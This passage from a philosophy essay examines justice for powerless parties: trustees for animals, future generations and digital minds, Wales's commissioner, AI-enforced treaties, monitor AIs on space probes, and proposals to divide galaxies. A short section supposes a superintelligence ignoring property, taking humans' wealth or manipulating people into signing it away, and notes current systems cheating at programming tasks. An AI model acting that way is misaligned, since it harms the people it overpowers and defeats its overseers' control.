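Even a few threats could do great harm if suffering takes fewer resources to cause than happiness, or matters more. The Arbital page gives an extreme example, which Yudkowsky credits to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose people are negotiating over the future, and a randomly chosen person will decide everything if they fail to agree. One person in 100 really would create a hell for everyone else that is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, failure would then have an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would rather let the 1% use every resource for something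 worthless than let the negotiations fail. Yudkowsky concludes that negotiations must not start from this fallback.

Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat. A law against threats would help, but Forethought is not sure that all parties would agree to it or that it would last.

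### Whether bought protection is justice

Suppose B pays A to keep C safe and A harms C anyway. A has broken its agreement with B, so B can demand its money back. C has no complaint under the agreement, and it can't object if B gives up the protection. Suppose B values C's safety at 5 units, and a new use for A's share would be worth 7 units more to A than the harmless use. A could then offer B 6 units to cancel the deal. B is acting only for itself, so it would accept, whereas a trustee for C would have a duty to refuse.

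A mutual-advantage theorist can answer that a hen is better off outside a cage, whatever the reason. The theorist can add, with Sugden, that people have duties of humanity as well as justice, and that impartial theories also need people who care. An impartial rule protects nobody unless people want to follow it, and Barry relied on their wish to justify themselves to others.

Sympathy has a different role in the two theories. In Barry's theory, C has the same claim whether or not anyone cares about C, and sympathy only helps people to respect that claim. In the bargain, what C gets depends on how much other people care. Two equally sentient animals would get different shares if one had ten admirers and the other had none, although the second would need help more. Moral trade can give C what justice requires, but B's willingness to trade for it is not what makes it just.

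### What would show that sympathy is enough

Whether sympathy would keep powerless parties safe is a separate and partly empirical question, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Forethought reports that people slaughtered more than 70 billion land animals in factory farms in 2025, although most people had other food available. It also estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth could earn at a 5% return. If greater wealth made people much more generous, that share would probably be higher.

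These facts don't show what would happen if protection required almost no sacrifice. Suppose food companies learned to make meat and eggs without animals, at the same price and with the same taste. If people then stopped keeping hens in cages, that would support the view that weak sympathy is enough when protection requires so little. If they kept the cages out of habit, or because they valued meat from real animals, that would be strong evidence against this view.

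Protection that costs more would be a harder test. People would have to vote for high enough taxes or find a voluntary scheme that worked. They would also have to protect animals that few people find appealing, such as farmed fish, and keep doing so after sympathisers lost an election or someone threatened to hurt the animals unless paid. For digital minds, a test could be whether companies accept slower or more expensive systems to avoid possible suffering when no law requires it and customers can't tell the difference.

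## Trustees and representatives for those who cannot speak

Sympathy for C can fade, and someone who has bargained for C's protection can later trade it away. A trustee argues, votes or bargains on C's behalf and has a duty to put C's interests first, whatever she feels about C. Philosophers have imagined trustees to work out what others owe to the powerless, and a few governments have appointed real ones to speak for people not yet born.

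### Trustees in Scanlon's and Rawls's theories

Scanlon tests a principle by whether anyone could reasonably reject it, but a hen can't consider principles. As Elmore (2021) explains in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality*, Scanlon thinks we can wrong only beings with judgment-sensitive attitudes. These are attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, for which it makes sense to ask for reasons. Scanlon nevertheless allowed that a contractualist could imagine trustees who judge principles on animals' behalf. If a hen's trustee could reasonably reject any principle that permits cages, then caging the hen wrongs the hen herself.

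Scanlon did not adopt this proposal. He thought causing an animal pain is wrong because pain is bad, but that it does not wrong the animal. On his view, a person who wants to relieve animals' suffering can reject principles that would require her to disregard it, but not principles that let others disregard it. Without a trustee, animals again depend largely on those who happen to care about them.

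Scanlon gave trustees to human beings who will never be able to assess reasons, on the grounds that they are born to humans. Elmore agrees with Matthew Talbert that this is prejudice in favour of our own species. Talbert pointed out that Scanlon already treats ordinary adults as if they had trustees, since his test depends on what they could reject if they thought carefully, whatever they actually say. This is a good argument for including hens, since someone could state hens' interests too.

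The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a utilitarian objection that trustees are a roundabout way to explain why cruelty is wrong. On this view, hurting a hen is wrong because she suffers, whatever a trustee would say. This explanation seems right, but a trustee could still be useful. Scanlon's test compares complaints, so someone has to state the hen's complaint before anyone can weigh it against the farmer's.

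Rawls used another kind of representative in *A Theory of Justice*, where he suggested thinking of the people in the original position as heads of families who want to further their descendants' interests. They speak only for relatives, out of affection, so nobody would speak for hens or digital minds. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin also objected that a head of family may have interests that conflict with those of his wife and children. Rawls's advice on deciding for someone else is more useful to a trustee. He recommends choosing what that person would accept if able to reason, and securing that person's primary goods if their aims are unknown.

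### Being heard, voting and vetoing

A trustee's power depends on what happens when she objects. If A and B only have to listen to her, they can still divide the 100 units 65 to 35, and C gets something only if the trustee persuades one of them to give it. A trustee with a veto secures 16.7 units for C, as in the original example.

The effect of a vote is harder to predict. Suppose A, B and the trustee have one vote each, and any two of them can decide who gets the surplus of 50 units. The third must accept the result and keep cooperating. The table shows the outcomes if each winning pair splits the surplus equally.

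| Trustee's power | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be heard, if A and B are unmoved | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| To vote, if A and B combine | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| To vote, if she combines with A | 65 | 10 | 25 |
| To vote, if she combines with B | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| To veto | 56.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

None of the three voting results is stable, because the loser can always offer one of the winners a better deal. If A and B are about to leave C out, the trustee can offer B 26 units of the surplus instead of 25 and keep 24 for C. A can then offer B 27. If all three pairs are equally likely, C gets 16.7 units on average, the same as with a veto, but has a one in three chance of getting nothing. Its chances are worse if A and B are used to working together. If A and B had five seats each and the trustee had one, she would cast the deciding vote whenever they disagreed, but would lose by ten to one whenever they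 agreed to leave C out.

Even a veto doesn't guarantee C a good share. If the trustee uses it, A, B and C return to 40, 10 and 0, so C gains nothing. A and B might offer C a single unit and wait. Since the trustee's duty is to C, she would have to accept unless she thought holding out would bring a better offer. The figure of 16.7 is based on the assumption that she bargains as well as A and B do.

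### What public trustees have done

Wales has a trustee for future generations who can insist that their interests be heard. A 2015 Act requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs, and it created a commissioner to promote this aim. In *Cymru Can* (2026), the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales says his role includes acting as a "guardian" for future generations, advising public bodies and monitoring their progress.

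His strongest power is to review how a public body applies the Act. The body must give him evidence and respond to his recommendations but does not have to follow them, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee. Commissioners had used this power only twice when the committee reported in March 2026, though the office has since listed another review (*Section 20 Review*, 2026). An economist told the committee that the office had £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

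The results are mixed. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales reports that 89% of the bodies under the Act replied to his 50 recommendations from 2025, and that they have adopted 22% of these and accepted 30%. Those are the office's own figures, and some bodies might have done the same things anyway. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee heard that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. Wales's Auditor General found that the Act had influenced planning but had not changed the whole system as Parliament intended. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned of "future-generations washing", in which public bodies adopt the Act's vocabulary and carry on as before.

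A dispute over the M4 motorway illustrates the limits of the Welsh Future Generations Commissioner's role, since he could warn ministers but had no power to stop a road. *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* (Price, 2026) reports that he urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" shortly before they were due to announce their plans. He cited that summer's extreme heat and wildfires.

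Other countries have tried stronger offices. Hungary's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2007 and elected the lawyer Sándor Fülöp to the post the next year. As an ombudsman, he could investigate complaints, and he could also take part in court cases. A law that took effect in 2012 merged his office with the general ombudsman's, and his successors have been deputies with less independence. Israel's commissioner could delay legislation, and two academics told the Welsh committee that such extensive powers led Israel to abolish the post after a single term. The Welsh office has survived for ten years with much weaker powers, though these two cases don't prove that strong trustees never last.

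The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. In it, governments promised to take account of later generations, but the declaration is not legally binding and creates no trustee with a vote or a veto. By July 2026 the Welsh Commissioner had reported contributing to UN discussions on long-term governance. The General Assembly plans to review the declaration in its 2028–29 session.

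### Who appoints the trustee and whom she serves

Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can usually take a bad trustee to court, but unborn people can't appoint, pay or dismiss those who represent them. In Wales, ministers fund the Future Generations Commissioner, who scrutinises them. He told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that new accounting rules also prevent him from saving up for his more expensive reviews. The committee recommended that ministers consider letting the Senedd appoint and fund him, and letting him challenge public bodies in court. These changes would make him more independent of ministers, but he would then depend on a Senedd elected only by living people.

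Trustees therefore have a reason to favour causes that also help living people. In *A Warning from the Future*, Walker (2026), the present Commissioner, tells the new government that people are suffering now partly because earlier governments chose short-term fixes. His office lists among its successes that 27 public bodies have supported his recommendation to seek living wage accreditation. These may be good policies, and it is sensible for someone with only a right to be heard to look for common ground. But they reveal little about whether a trustee can win when future people need something that present voters would have to pay for. The Act's goals also describe Wales in 2050, when many present voters will still be alive. Nobody has such an obvious reason to speak for people who, in 300 years, would drink from a river poisoned by today's waste.

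### How a trustee learns what C needs

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword by Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old in 2050. She thanks the people of the 2020s for clean air and for taking difficult decisions. Adults in the 2020s wrote her lines, so she approves of what they were trying to do. A real ten-year-old in 2050 might wish they had built more houses or roads. The Senedd committee thanked the children in its focus groups for representing future generations' views, but those children are alive now and can speak only for themselves.

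A trustee can still know some things about people who do not exist yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that we can recognise a right to subsistence without knowing who will hold it. It adds that some predictions become safer the further ahead we look, such as the prediction that a resource will have run out, which is more likely to be true in 300 years than in 30. A trustee can therefore object with confidence to poisoned water or exhausted soil. She can't be nearly as sure how many of the 100 units later people will want, or whether they would accept a smaller share in return for something else. If the decision also affects how many people will exist, she must decide whether she represents only the people who will be born or also those who could have been born.

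Animals are easier to represent in one respect, because a trustee can watch them. Elmore describes dogs that look from the leash to their owner when they want a walk. He argues that a dog's trustee could reject principles that let an owner hurt the dog, or neglect it once it has come to rely on him. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka proposed making domesticated animals citizens, with people to interpret what they want. In *Sentientist Politics* (2018), Alasdair Cochrane argued for giving animals dedicated political representatives. But one trustee for all animals would have to take sides between foxes and hens, so she would need a principle for comparing their claims as well as knowledge of what each wants.

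Watching a digital mind is less informative, because its maker may have trained it to seem content. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests something like child protection services, since an owner could imprison or mistreat a mind inside a private computer without anyone noticing. An inspector could be a digital mind that reports any crime it finds and forgets everything else.

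They also suggest keeping earlier versions of a digital mind and letting them approve or veto later changes after seeing the effects. An earlier version would make a good trustee in some ways, since it would know the mind well and the change would not have altered its judgment. But this safeguard would not help a mind whose maker had designed it to be compliant from the start.

### Votes and vetoes for copied minds

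If every copy of a mind can vote, people with enough computers can win elections. Suppose 100 people vote on a proposal and 60 oppose it. A company that supports it could make 21 copies of a mind that agrees, and the proposal would pass 61 to 60. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or give up the rule of one person, one vote.

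This is awkward because they also think minds with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, however those minds came into existence. They reply that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. For example, the law might limit the political power of copies that someone made illegally, to deter others. They also hold that running a mind twice produces twice as much experience. So a copy's suffering could count in full even if all the copies had to share one vote, and a trustee could press each copy's claim to decent treatment without adding to the maker's votes.

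Dividing resources is harder, because a group's size affects its share as well as its votes. Suppose A and B bargain with trustees for 98 digital minds over a surplus of 50 units, and everyone values units linearly. The Nash solution splits the surplus equally among the parties whose consent is required.

| Who has a veto for the digital minds | A | B | All the digital minds | Each digital mind |
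|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trustee for all 98 | 56.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 0.17 |
| A separate trustee for each | 40.5 | 10.5 | 49 | 0.5 |

As behind the veil of ignorance, if each copy of a mind counts as a separate party, whoever makes more copies gains, and if all the copies count as one party, each gets a smaller share. Neither option is satisfactory without limits on copying. Bostrom and Shulman similarly conclude that a society could not maintain a basic income for long if people could create new recipients quickly and cheaply.

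### Why the strong would accept a trustee

A defender of mutual advantage can object that a trustee has no power until A and B agree to give her some, and that a veto for C would leave each of them with about 8.3 fewer units. A and B therefore need either an impartial reason to admit her, such as the belief that C's interests count equally, or sympathy for C.

If only B cares about C, sympathy gives B little immediate reason to give anything up for a seat. A would want at least 8.3 units to accept the veto, so B would give up 16.7 units in all. C would gain exactly that amount, which B could have given to C directly. But a seat might last longer than B's concern. B may expect to care less in future, or fear that its successors won't care at all, and it can use its influence now to protect C from both.

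Institutions sometimes outlast the motives that created them. Their staff and supporters defend them, other people come to rely on them, and abolishing them takes effort. In May 2026, Wales elected a new government under Plaid Cymru, which had promised to review the Act and work with the Commissioner. This is early evidence at best, because the review could strengthen or weaken the office. A mutual-advantage theorist could accept a trustee on this basis, since A and B may leave her in place even if they no longer care about C.

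A and B will keep C's trustee only if they would lose more than they gain by removing her. Suppose that abolishing her seat would lead to protests and delay, and that A and B would each lose 4 units as a result. They would then tolerate a trustee who took up to 4 units from each of them, so C could keep 8 units but not 16.7. If the parties divide the resources only once, the trustee needs her seat only until they settle, but A and B have the most to gain by removing her just before then.

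AI might make institutions much harder to remove. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that exact copies of a mind committed to a constitution could go on enforcing it. They say such minds might protect minority rights, but also tyrannical rule. A constitution could then long outlast everyone who wanted it, whether or not it gave C a seat.

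## Whether impartial shares would be stable and enforceable

Under equal thirds, or with a trustee who has a veto, A gets less than it could get otherwise, and it may not put up with that for long. A defender of mutual advantage can object that people who could get more by force will not keep to impartial shares, and that such shares are therefore either out of reach or not what justice requires.

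The objection is stronger against some divisions than others. If A and B split the 100 units equally, A gets 50, which is 10 more than its fallback of 40. A would prefer 65 but would lose by breaking off the agreement. Under equal thirds, A gets only 33.3 units and would do better to walk away. A and B would do better still to expel C, because together they would gain C's 33.3 units. Equal thirds are therefore stable only if A and B expect penalties or guilt that outweigh this joint gain.

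### Motive, enforcement and the meaning of justice

The objection combines claims about psychology, institutions and the meaning of justice. The psychological claim is that strong parties don't care enough about fairness to accept less than they could take. The institutional claim is that nobody can make them accept less. Neither of these two claims implies the other. For example, many people who would rather not pay tax pay it because the state can collect it.

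Even if strong parties are selfish and nobody can stop them, it doesn't follow that a standard must be obeyed to count as a standard of justice. In a country where every official takes bribes and no court will convict them, most of us would still call the bribes unjust.

The principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible doesn't support the claim about meaning here, because A can give up 31.7 units and simply doesn't want to. This defence is more plausible if A would be acting alone. If A kept to a third while B broke the terms, B might take whatever A gave up, and C would still have nothing. Hobbes thought that a person who keeps faith where nobody else does makes himself prey to others, so the laws of nature require him to want everyone to follow them but don't require him to follow them alone. This excuses A from a useless sacrifice until B is ready to comply, but it doesn't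 make the resulting division just.

### Rawls on how a just society lasts

Rawls agreed that stability matters, and he devoted much of the last part of *A Theory of Justice* to it. A just society is stable, in his sense, if people who grow up in it come to want to keep its rules, strongly enough to resist ordinary temptations. He saw two dangers. A person may want to shirk while others do their part, or he may stop doing his part because he suspects others will shirk. Hobbes relied on a sovereign to remove both dangers. Rawls thought a shared sense of justice could largely remove them, provided people knew that others had it too.

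Rawls described how a sense of justice might develop. Children come to love parents who plainly love them. Later they come to trust members of a group who do their share, and finally they become attached to the principles behind institutions that have benefited them and the people they care about. At each stage, people respond to good treatment in kind. Rawls argued that his principles would win more loyalty than utilitarianism, which may require the worst-off to accept less so that better-off people can gain. He also asked whether acting justly is good for the person who does it, since otherwise people might come to regret their sense of justice.

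Rawls later decided that this argument assumed too much agreement about how to live. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* treats his *Political Liberalism* (1993) as a new version of the argument for stability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* describes his aim as showing how unity can last despite the many worldviews that free institutions allow. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. He contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, such as a treaty that two states keep only while neither could gain by breaking it. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe tolerated each other in this way, and either side might have stopped once it grew strong enough.

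This account explains well how a just society could last, but it explains less about how one could begin among parties as unequal as A, B and C. A did not grow up under equal thirds, and C has never done anything for A that A could repay. Rival powers dividing space might share no institutions they could have grown attached to.

### Whether workability should decide what is just

Barry argued that mutual advantage fails partly because self-interested people will cheat. Cross calls this "strange ground on which to decide the matter of justice". He also reports Wolff's point that cheating threatens a society only if it is widespread and accumulates, and whether it does depends on the circumstances. Both remarks are about Barry's argument, but they also apply to the objection to impartial shares. If the amount of cheating can't show that a bargain is unjust, neither can A's strength show that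 about equal thirds.

Cross nevertheless thinks Barry had a reason to link justice with motives. On Cross's reading, Barry expected justice to get people to act against their own interests. A theory of justice must then appeal to a motive that people really have, such as the wish Barry describes to justify oneself to others, though other motives may sometimes override it. Cross concludes that mutual advantage would fail as a theory of justice even if it were perfectly stable, because it only coordinates people's pursuit of their own interests. A follower of Hobbes would reply that this assumes the point in dispute, that justice can require more than a person's long-term interest does.

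Stability alone does not make a division just. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that a future dictator could design the people he ruled to approve of him, and would then not need to watch them. His regime might be more stable than any democracy. Rawls could still condemn it, because the parties in his original position first choose principles under fair conditions and only then check whether those principles would last.

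Instability does affect what people should try to build. Suppose B is willing to share equally, but nobody can get A to accept less than 40 units. An impartial theorist could then recommend shares of 40, 30 and 30, the closest to equality that A will allow. The others would give A the additional 6.7 units only to secure its cooperation. They wouldn't owe A those units, so they could justly stop providing them once A could no longer demand them.

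### The cost of competing for bargaining power

Shares that follow power seem to avoid these problems, since nobody has to be made to accept them. But power changes. With linear values, the Nash solution gives A

(100 + A's fallback − B's fallback) / 2

Suppose A and B divide 100 units every year, and each gets its fallback (what it would have without an agreement) plus half of what remains. With fallbacks of 40 for A and 10 for B, A gets 65. If A's fallback later drops to 20 and B's rises to 40, A's share falls to 40. B then has a reason to reopen the agreement, and A has a reason to prevent this while it is still stronger. A stands to lose 25 units a year, so an attack that used up 60 of A's units but kept B weak would save A more than that within three years. If both could rely on equal shares whoever became stronger, A would not have this reason to fear B's growth.

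Under the formula, each side also gains by preparing for a conflict that neither wants. An extra unit of fallback raises a party's share by half a unit. Suppose adding a unit of fallback uses up 0.3 units, perhaps on fortifications, and each party can add ten. The table shows what each party has left after this spending.

| | B buys none | B buys ten |
|---|---|---|
| A buys none | A 65, B 35 | A 60, B 37 |
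| A buys ten | A 67, B 30 | A 62, B 32 |

Each party does better by buying a stronger fallback, whatever the other does. When both buy, the division is still 65 and 35, but each has spent 3 units, so 6 are lost. If every added unit of fallback required the same spending, they would have reason to continue until their fallbacks added up to 100. If they bought equally, each would add 25 units to its fallback, and together they would lose 15 units. More realistically, each further unit would require more spending, and each party would stop when it had to spend more than half a unit to add another.

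Weapons can make the waste worse. If a weapon adds a unit to A's fallback by taking one from B's, it raises A's share by a unit, so A would give up almost a unit to get it. If two rivals each spent 0.9 units on each of ten such weapons, they would lose 18 units in total, and the division between them would not change. Gauthier's proviso excludes gains from threats of this kind, but it would still reward A for building a spare factory merely to depend less on B.

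*How to make the future better* suggests an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or a bigger role for democracies outside the United States in the supply of computer chips, to stop any one country from dominating after AGI is developed. A country has more bargaining power if others can't do without its chips. The essay warns that many of the steps it recommends carry risks, including furthering an arms race.

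An impartial rule removes the incentive to arm only if people expect the rule to last. If A thinks it could overturn equal shares by force, A still has reason to buy weapons. Because this arms competition is costly, power-based shares are not a cheap alternative to enforcement, and A and B could both gain from an enforcer who stopped the competition. But the cost doesn't prove that impartial shares would be stable.

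### Contracts enforced by AI

Binmore thought that a whole society's agreement has no outside enforcer. Advanced AI might provide one through the unbreakable contracts that Forethought hopes for.

Forethought explains how people might use AGI to enforce a constitution. They would train an AGI to enforce the text and give it control of the police and army, or build all military and police machines to obey the text. They would store copies of the AGI in several places so that nobody could destroy them all. From time to time they would restart the original version to check that later ones had not drifted from its goals. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, but each would have to verify that all the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. To do this, researchers would need to understand the inside of an AI system well enough to tell what it will do. Forethought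 thinks both countries would probably want some treaties of this kind, to avoid the losses of war and economic conflict.

In the example, A and B could agree not to buy extra fallback, and each would save 3 units. They could also settle their shares before learning who will be stronger. Suppose each has an even chance of ending up in A's position or B's and expects both sides to buy ten units of fallback. Each can then expect an average of 47 units, halfway between 62 and 32, whereas a binding agreement to share equally gives each 50. This would be the kind of agreement that Brennan and Buchanan's insurance argument depends on, one that nobody can reopen.

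Binding contracts make people keep to the terms they accept, but they don't give anyone a reason to accept fair ones. Once A knows it is the stronger party, it will sign for 65 units but not for 50, and C will still be left out. Gauthier's constrained maximisers would matter less, because a machine could guarantee the compliance he wanted people's dispositions to guarantee, but his question of which terms are fair would remain.

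In space, a division might last even without an enforcer. Forethought considers the possibility that star systems will be much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever held a system at the start could then keep it indefinitely, whether it had been allocated by "finders keepers", an auction or something more principled. Equal thirds would be as durable as any other division if C's share came with its own defences, but it would be hard to get A and B to hand that share over. The parties might also have little time to agree, since Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output could send small, very fast probes to every star system in our galaxy and to the other galaxies within reach.

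### A monitor on every probe

Punishing violations after the event is nearly useless over intergalactic distances. If someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years, and each would prefer to leave the punishment to the others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes to prevent violations on the spot. The name comes from Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people.

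Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI called the nightwatchman. It would remain powerful enough to defeat anyone in the new settlement, and it would check how people there used their computers and heavy industry. It would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. The settlers could govern themselves as they liked, so long as they did not seize other people's territory, create suffering on an astronomical scale or do anything that might destroy the universe. They could conceivably destroy it by triggering vacuum decay, a change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all the matter it reached. Nobody knows whether vacuum decay can be triggered, but Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that a technologically mature civilisation could do it deliberately.

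The nightwatchmen could also stop a wasteful race to claim territory. Without rules, groups might use up much of the stars' energy sending faster probes to get there first. As in the competition for fallbacks, if everyone speeds up equally, they end up with the same territory and less energy. The nightwatchmen could also enforce trades between galaxies. Without them, someone on Earth who made a deal with someone in the Andromeda galaxy might keep their side of it for two million years before hearing that the other had cheated.

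Such a system would have to be extremely reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all settlements and the whole future, to be far below one. With a billion settlements and independent failures, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in each would make at least one failure about 63% likely. Failures might not be independent, because identical nightwatchmen would share any flaw. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. Using one design everywhere gives a 1% chance that every settlement is at risk. Using ten different designs makes it very unlikely that all are flawed, but gives a nearly 10% chance that at least one is. Using several designs is therefore safer if the danger is a local theft, but riskier if a single failure could destroy everything.

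Forethought also acknowledges that the nightwatchmen might have to watch every large industrial site, and that a bad code could become permanent. A broad code that is hard to change might block moral progress, while dangerous groups might evade a narrow or easily changed one. One remedy is for the nightwatchmen to switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other, but this would leave victims of cruelty within a galaxy unprotected. Forethought says it would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

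How C fares depends largely on what that code contains. A nightwatchman that only protected property and prevented extreme suffering would keep C from being tortured, but it would also protect A's 65 units and B's 35 from anyone who wanted to give C a share. It could protect an equal three-way split just as firmly. Forethought mentions that nightwatchmen might collect taxes for public goods, but leaves open how people would choose the code.

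### Whether a superintelligence would respect property

Some people doubt that human property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence. Property depends on legal records that courts and police uphold, and an AI stronger than every court and army could ignore those records. The Aztecs were rich, but their wealth didn't protect them from the Spanish. Several AIs might respect one another's property to avoid war and still take ours, because we would not be parties to their agreement. An AI that obeyed the exact wording of the law might still persuade people to sign away everything they own. Even an AI that cared about everyone might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it was built.

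The usual reply is that developers already train AI systems to follow written specifications that require them to obey the law. If that training works for far more capable systems, they would begin by upholding existing institutions, and the wealthy and powerful people overseeing the change would want them to. The main difficulty is that rules written for assistants may not control a system that could overpower its makers. Current systems sometimes cheat at programming tasks despite their training.

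These doubts count against bargained shares as much as impartial ones. A and B would be as powerless as C compared with such an AI, and on the mutual-advantage view the AI would owe them nothing once they had nothing to offer it. They would be safe only if its makers had given it a reason to care about them or about the rules. The AI could then enforce equal thirds as easily as 65 and 35, because A's former strength would no longer limit it. Strength would still matter earlier, when people were deciding what to build.

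### Who would agree to create the enforcer

An enforcer able to restrain A must be stronger than A, so A will try to prevent its creation unless A expects to gain from it. Suppose A and B would otherwise each waste 3 units competing for fallbacks. An enforcer that prevented this could give C those 6 units and leave A with 62 and B with 32, no worse off than they would be without it. A and B would still prefer to keep the 6 units, so C would get them only if someone whose help they needed insisted on it. Equal thirds would need much more support. Either A would have to believe in fairness, or a group would have to be strong enough to create the enforcer without A.

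Timing makes this harder. Forethought argues that the nightwatchmen must be in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for territory, since a rogue settlement might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman sent later. The party closest to launching such a probe has the most to gain by refusing to accept them. A weaker party therefore has its best chance of securing agreement early, while nobody is sure who will be ahead or while the leader still depends on others.

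### Evidence that would bear on the dispute

The claim about motives can be tested. Researchers could repeat Weidinger and colleagues' hypothetical second round with large sums at stake and let the winners overturn the division. Historians could also compare how states bound by arms-control treaties behaved after the balance of power had moved in their favour, which would provide evidence closer to the real case.

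Engineers and governments could test the claim about enforcement on a small scale by building an AI to enforce a limited agreement, paying experts to try to corrupt it, and letting the weaker side inspect everything. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggests giving people ten times their present resources, watching what goes wrong, and repeating the step several times before anyone leaves the solar system. This would reveal some failures while people were still close enough to correct them, though a party planning to break the rules might wait until the last step.

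A hypothetical case can show whether two people disagree about stability or about what justice means, though no experiment could settle the second question. Suppose enforcement took no resources and never failed, so that equal thirds would last forever. A critic who would then accept that A owes C a third was worried only about whether the terms would hold, while one who still said that A owes C nothing, because A gains nothing by including C, was objecting to the claim about what justice means.

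## How proposed divisions of space fare on each view

Before a machine can enforce property in space, someone has to decide who owns what. The epilogue and supplement to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, suggest how to decide this. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to regulate AI together and delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

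Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept the space material out of the main scenario because they worried that discussing which kind of auction should allocate galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

### What the plan gives to whom

Everyone would receive a ticket to part of space. A commenter on *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety, puts the average ticket at one ten-billionth of everything humanity could reach. By one rough estimate, that region contains as much matter as 20 billion galaxies like ours, so the average ticket would cover the equivalent of two galaxies.

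Its critics say people could sell their tickets for assets on Earth, perhaps after a waiting period. The supplement also considers releasing 10% of space now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium, and a scheme in the epilogue gives 10% to people who behaved altruistically. Colonies would have to obey universal bans on slavery and torture. The monitor on every probe, an idea Forethought took from this supplement, would stop colonies from seizing what belongs to others.

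One objection to dividing space by bargaining power is that people who expected it would compete for position when they should be cooperating to reduce the dangers of AI. Even a selfish party can accept this objection, since the competition wastes everyone's resources. But it supports almost any rule people would trust, including a lottery with a single winner. Giving everyone an equal chance in that lottery requires the further premise that people's interests count equally.

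The treaty behind the plan does depend on bargaining power. Alexander says China agrees partly because it is losing the race and would do better with an enforced tie, while the United States fears that nobody can control what is happening. Both governments also confine AI-driven growth to monitored zones. If one economy grew by 150% a year and an equally large one by 100%, the first would be about nine times as big after ten years. Other countries get access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates, but Alexander says this isn't strictly necessary, because they can't do much with AI by themselves. He calls it "a nice gesture for our utopian scenario".

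Gauthier's bargainers would see no need to give everyone a ticket. If A claims a galaxy that B could never have reached, A doesn't break Gauthier's proviso, because B is no worse off than if A did not exist. People without rockets therefore get a ticket only if those who have rockets need something from them. Someone behind the veil of ignorance, who might turn out to live in any country, would want everyone to have a ticket. On Scanlon's test, a farmer in a poor country could object if he got nothing merely because his country has no data centres.

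The reward for altruists is also hard to explain as a bargain. A self-interested party might promise it in advance to encourage good behaviour, but once people had behaved well, the party would gain nothing by giving the reward. Critics add that people would learn to look altruistic. Infants and hens couldn't earn the reward.

### Selling a galaxy

The main criticism is that letting people sell their tickets would turn the wealth of one decade into permanent inequality. If all the galaxies together cost as much as everything people now own, about $500 trillion, each would cost $25,000, and someone with $100 billion could buy four million. At a hundredth of that price, the same fortune would buy 400 million, or 2% of all the galaxies within reach. Sales at so low a price might not last, though, since whoever held power a thousand years later could declare them unfair and reverse them.

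Critics compare the plan to Russia's privatization after the fall of the Soviet Union. Ordinary citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies.

The commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that there would be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, but that depends on the price people would accept. At $10,000 each, investors could buy all eight billion people's tickets for $80 trillion, well within the roughly $260 trillion they have to invest. At $1 million each, they could buy out only about 3% of people. Sellers in the scenario would be less desperate than many Russians were in the 1990s. According to *Introducing Plan A*, everyone receives a dividend of $1.6 million a year by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. But the dividend doesn't protect people who sell because they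 don't know what a galaxy will be worth.

All this assumes that the tickets will be honored. *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules the belief that people will soon be able to exchange OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies, on the grounds that property rights probably won't survive superintelligence. If that is right, people who sold their tickets early for goods on Earth would have made the better deal.

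Critics of the plan say the inequality would affect how long people live, not only how luxuriously. With advanced technology, lifespan might grow almost in proportion to resources, so an owner of 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as an owner of one. This makes the inequality sound worse, but it also weakens a common argument against it. If each further year is worth as much as the last, Harsanyi's chooser cares only about the total number of years, not who gets them. The critics therefore need to give priority to whoever has least, as Rawls did, or rely on the complaint of the person who dies so much sooner. Even that person would live for an extremely long time, so her complaint is weaker than that of C, who has nothing.

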